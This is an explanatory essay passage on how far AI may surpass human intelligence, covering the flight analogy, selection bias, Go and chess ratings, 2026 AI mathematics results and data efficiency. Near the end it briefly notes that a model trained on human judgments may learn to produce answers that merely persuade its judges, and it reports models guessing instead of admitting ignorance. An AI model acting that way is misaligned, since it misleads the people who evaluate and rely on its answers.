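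Suppose intelligence were easy to build, and a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough. He argues that evolution would still have made human brains complicated and efficient. Large brains and long childhoods are such a burden to an animal that selection would favour any trick that saved neurons or experience. Evolution tests millions of individuals in every generation anyway, so finding these tricks would take no extra testing. Some of the complexity may also have little to do with ability, since an animal needs instincts that direct its intelligence towards survival and reproduction.

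Sceptics about flight could have made the same mistake in the 1890s. Birds flap, soar without effort and adjust to every gust, and nobody understood how. Kokotajlo suspected that the decisive factor was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He then had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He proposes that the corresponding factors for AI are network size and training length. A sceptic who points to some property of the brain must therefore show that AI needs it, and that engineers would still lack it once networks were large enough.

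This is a sound objection to a bad argument, but it is much weaker as positive evidence, as Kokotajlo himself says. His engine data are incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. We also know from physics what the decisive factor in flight is, and can calculate, for example, that an aircraft flying at 13 metres a second with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 needs about 1.6 watts per newton of weight. We have no such formula for the size of network needed to design a drug.

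Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent. Researchers have known for decades that it depends mainly on temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, but improving these has not yet led to a commercial power station. Intelligence like ours may also be much harder to reach than flight, since flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one lineage has produced a technological civilisation.

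To show that more power makes design easier, Kokotajlo imagined a crude craft with a rotor at each end and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it upright, so even with unlimited power, a designer would still have to work out how to control the craft.

*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* uses the history of flight to argue that AI should learn from the brain, because the Wright brothers studied birds closely and tested their ideas about lift in a wind tunnel. Kokotajlo thinks such insight determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. If so, engineers may not need to understand the brain to match it.

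However, matching a brain is different from far exceeding it. Kokotajlo's comparison is about how hard it will be to build powerful AI and how soon it might arrive. Aircraft later far exceeded birds in speed and payload, but the engine data end with machines that could barely fly, so we can't infer from them how far AI could surpass people.

### Which comparisons people remember

Kokotajlo wants a thorough survey of attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical. Nobody seems to have done one. Without it, people argue from the cases that come to mind, and aircraft, which they see every day, come to mind more easily than flapping machines that never left the ground.

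Suppose engineers have tried to match 100 products of evolution and succeeded with 40. If people remember 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, they will recall 36 successes and 12 failures. Engineers will then seem to have succeeded 75 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 40 per cent.

A fair survey would list biological abilities first and then look at how well engineers had matched them. It would include solar panels, which capture a far larger share of the energy in sunlight than crops do but can't grow or repair themselves, and mechanical hearts, which mostly keep patients alive until a donor heart becomes available. The researchers would have to choose their measures in advance, because whether an albatross outperforms an airliner depends on how we count the energy it gets from the wind. They would also have to decide how to treat unfinished work.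 A survey in 1900 would have counted flight as a failure, and one today might wrongly do the same with running robots.

### How far successes should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a success in engineering should affect our view of minds. Suppose, for illustration, that we begin with even odds that cognitive headroom is large. Suppose also that engineers would beat evolution in a case such as flight with probability 0.9 if it is large, and 0.6 if it is small. The second figure is high because engineers can use fuels, metals and sizes that no animal can, whatever the limits of thought.

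A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Even odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of large headroom |
|---|---|---|
| A success in a case chosen in advance | 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 | 60 per cent |
| At least one success among three cases | 0.999/0.936 = 1.07 | 52 per cent |
| A failure in a case chosen in advance | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 | 20 per cent |

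The middle row shows what we learn when someone looks at three cases and reports only that one of them succeeded. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, with large headroom and 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936, without it. An example picked because it worked is therefore almost worthless as evidence. A failure would be stronger evidence than a success, but legged robots have not clearly failed, since engineers are still improving them.

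Each additional success adds less evidence than it would if the successes were independent. Wings and eyes are relevant to minds mainly because evolution made all of them, so each case is evidence about the same thing, which is how easy evolved designs are to beat in general. Suppose that they are generally easy to beat with probability 0.8 if cognitive headroom is large and 0.2 if it is small, and that engineers always succeed when they are easy to beat and succeed half the time when they aren't. One success still gives a 60 per cent probability of large headroom. Ten successes give just under 80 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if they were independent. Further successes can't raise the probability above 80 per cent, because even certainty that evolved designs are generally easy to beat would leave open whether the brain is an exception.

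## Tests of AI systems against human performance

Aircraft and cameras provide little evidence about minds, but machines now perform many cognitive tasks, so we can compare their results with people's directly. Whatever kept human brains from growing, if a machine beats every person at a task, this proves that better-than-human performance is possible, but for that task only. The win alone doesn't show whether the machine thought better, thought faster, made more attempts or had help from people.

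### Chess and Go

Games allow the most exact comparison, because chess and Go players have ratings that predict their results. A player whose rating is d points above an opponent's should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 points predicts 99 per cent.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human player, 2,882, in 2014. The best programs are rated about 3,650, which implies that they would score almost 99 per cent of the points against Carlsen at his peak. The gap is approximate because programs earn these ratings by playing one another, not people.

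In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. That score, 80 per cent, corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, rated that version of AlphaGo at 3,739 on their own scale and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. If five games are enough to place Lee at about 3,500, AlphaGo Zero was almost 1,700 points ahead of him, and he could have expected to win about one game in 16,000 against it.

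AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through many possible continuations before each move. When it instead played the move its network ranked highest, without looking ahead, its rating fell to 3,055, more than 400 points below Lee's. Its initial evaluation of a position was therefore worse than his, and its whole lead came from examining far more positions than a person can. This search would have been little use without a network good enough to pick out the continuations worth examining.

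A high rating can also hide weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. One of the team, a strong amateur, then learned the new program's method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

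### How much room a task leaves

The rating formula also shows how room for improvement can run out, for example when the weaker player never beats a perfect opponent but draws some games.

| Share of games the weaker player draws | Perfect player's score | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 per cent | 0 points |
| 1 in 5 | 90 per cent | about 380 points |
| 1 in 50 | 99 per cent | about 800 points |
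| 1 in 500 | 99.9 per cent | about 1,200 points |

Noughts and crosses belongs in the first row. In chess, the top programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions to get fewer draws. The programs may draw so often because they play almost perfectly, or because they share weaknesses. If a human champion could draw one game in 50 against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's Elo rating would be about 800 points higher than the champion's, however intelligent the perfect player was.

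Chaos limits weather forecasting because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only 1.5 × log₂(10), or about 5 days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, found about the same gain in detailed simulations. They put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks, because the smallest disturbances grow much faster than larger ones. AI systems already forecast the weather faster than conventional programs and often more accurately, but even a far more intelligent forecaster would not know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

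No one has come near a comparable limit in mathematics. Some statements have no proof, but people have proved only a tiny part of what is provable. Tests in mathematics also give unusually clear results, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, whether a person or a machine found it.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture set a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts this as a significant autonomous contribution to research.

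On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the problems are fully solved and another 27 per cent are solved in special cases. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

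The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

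Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI assistance.

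A few famous successes could still be a misleading sample if people forget the failures. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, most of them in the wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the best single year had four. The Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence than an example chosen because it worked, since people had named it as a test long in advance. Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* in 2014 as an example of a task for a very powerful AI, and Yudkowsky calls it the challenge that people most often named as a warning sign.

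### Speed, attempts and human guidance

Faster thinking can't fully explain these results. According to Leech and colleagues, each October result took about three hours of computing and very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person thinking at the speed of ordinary speech (150 words a minute) would need 80 to 1,700 hours to get through that many tokens. That is two weeks to ten months of full-time work, and mathematicians had spent far longer on many of these problems.

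The number of attempts matters more. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded with about 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and publish only what succeeds, whereas a mathematician can't work seriously on 4,000 open problems in a lifetime.

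*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a controlled test that counted AI's failures as well as its successes. Five AI systems attempted 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of up to $300 for each problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two problems, or 3 per cent, at a cost of up to $10,000 for each success. The other four systems solved none. The 3 per cent score is better than it sounds, because $300 would pay a mathematician for only a few hours, and few people have ever solved a problem of this kind that quickly.

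The amount of human guidance varied widely. OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The tokens for an earlier set of ten results cost about $2,000, but people then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

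Alpöge contributed a great deal to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of one of the fields on which the proof depends. In August, Anthropic had reported an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function. The comparison suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though Claude may also have improved between August and November.

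### Signs of better thinking

Finding a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years looks like a sign of higher-quality intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but people might have found one eventually. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if he can complete it, the machine's advantage on this problem will have been that it found a proof sooner.

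The content of the proofs is better evidence. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent many years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She says the AI proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes researchers had been using. Another October result settles a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. A system that could only repeat the views in its training data would have had trouble reaching that answer.

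Other results depend heavily on existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer recognises his own favourite trick, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He still calls these solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians often make progress by applying a method from one field to another, but each knows only a few fields well. A model trained on most of the literature can try far more combinations, so its advantage may come partly from broader knowledge rather than deeper reasoning.

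The proofs are often badly explained. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Five days after the release of the Riemann proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, shortened it by a factor of more than 200, from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that both versions are correct. His guide for human readers is already 265 pages long, but it still relies on 13 statements it does not prove. The unit distance result was much easier to understand. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

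### What a larger budget buys

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a Claude model, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves the effective key strength of a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key therefore cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

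The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. In 60 hours, a 20-watt brain uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 12 cents at the electricity price used earlier. Most of the $100,000 paid for things other than electricity, such as the chips. But if we assume, for illustration, that a tenth paid for electricity, the machine used 100,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as 83,000 brains would use in the same time.

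| Yardstick | Claude's attack | What the same budget buys from people |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 hours | about a week and a half of one expert's work |
| Money | $100,000 | 1,000 hours of an expert at $100 an hour |
| Energy, if electricity was a tenth of the price | 100,000 kilowatt-hours | 5 million hours of brain activity |

Experts had certainly spent more than a week and a half on HAWK, and probably more than 1,000 hours, without finding the attack. The machine did better than they did on time and money, but it may have done far worse on energy, since 5 million hours is about 570 years of continuous thought.

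This is the clearest case of a machine benefiting from the absence of an evolutionary constraint, because no animal could eat enough to power 83,000 brains. Machines also have the advantages of long training runs and exact copying because they are free of biological limits.

Several causes of these results have nothing to do with biology. The models learned mathematics from papers that people wrote, and people chose the problems. Developers can use Lean to reject wrong proofs automatically, and so can human mathematicians. Companies paid for the computing because they were competing with each other. We can't infer from these results how a wider birth canal would have affected human intelligence, because nobody has compared two systems that differ only in size with two brains that differ in the same way. A small network that learned and searched well might have found some of the same proofs.

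### Where machines remain weaker or uneven

Success in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is remarkable for a model that wasn't built to control robots, but we would expect a healthy adult to do better with his or her own body. People practise movement from birth, with senses and reflexes that natural selection has refined over hundreds of millions of years.

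Models also differ widely in how often they guess instead of responding "I don't know". In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis asked models factual questions and measured how often each one had guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50 per cent |
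| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4 per cent |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. A model that guesses on 59 per cent of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4 per cent gives about two. Because the rates vary so widely, frequent guessing is unlikely to be an unavoidable weakness of machines. How often a model guesses probably depends on how its company trains it, and a model that rarely guesses may be more cautious rather than better informed.

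Williams thinks the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. The two largely agree about where machines are strongest, but they differ over how much important work has a quick and reliable test and how well a skill learned on such work carries over to other work.

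### How much data machines need

Language models learn from far more text than any person reads. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at four to five orders of magnitude. A child takes in perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 125,000 years to read that many words.

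The comparison is not quite fair to machines, because children also learn from what they see, touch and do, and they start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. Language models also learn dozens of languages and thousands of technical subjects from the same text, while a child learns one or two languages and a little about other subjects. For basic language skills, the gap is much smaller. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) describes a contest in which researchers trained models on 100 million words or fewer. On a set of language tests, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words, though they did this by going over the same text many times.

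Learning a new task after training is a separate skill, and machines have recently improved at it very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored less than 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with software adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard software.

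Machines still need enormous amounts of data to acquire general knowledge, but once they have it, they can learn some new tasks from about as little experience as a person needs. This need for data hardly matters when data are plentiful. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. A person's ability to learn from little data is much more valuable when each new piece of data requires a slow experiment.

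### Does training on human work set a ceiling?

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. This doesn't necessarily limit them to the writers' abilities, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factorise it, which may be far beyond the writer's ability.

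A model can also surpass the people it imitates by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose that many chess players all play the best move 40 per cent of the time and three worse moves 20 per cent of the time each. A model that always plays their most common move will be right every time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. By the rating formula, it would score about 95 per cent against the best players in its training data. The method fails when most people make the same mistake. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way.

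Further training can do without human examples. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver and colleagues compared it with a similar network trained on the moves of human experts. That network played better at first and was better at predicting what a professional would play, but imitating people limited its later progress, and AlphaGo Zero became better at winning.

Developers can do something similar in mathematics, where a model can attempt many proofs and learn from those that a checker accepts. These can include proofs its makers did not know, so their knowledge need not limit the model. In work with no automatic check, people usually have to judge the results. A machine may still exceed human performance there, because people can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had. However, it may stop improving once its judges can no longer tell which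 of two answers is better, or start to produce answers that merely persuade them. The judges can sometimes wait for real-world results, but a clinical trial of a new drug takes years, while AlphaGo Zero learned the result of a game of Go within minutes.
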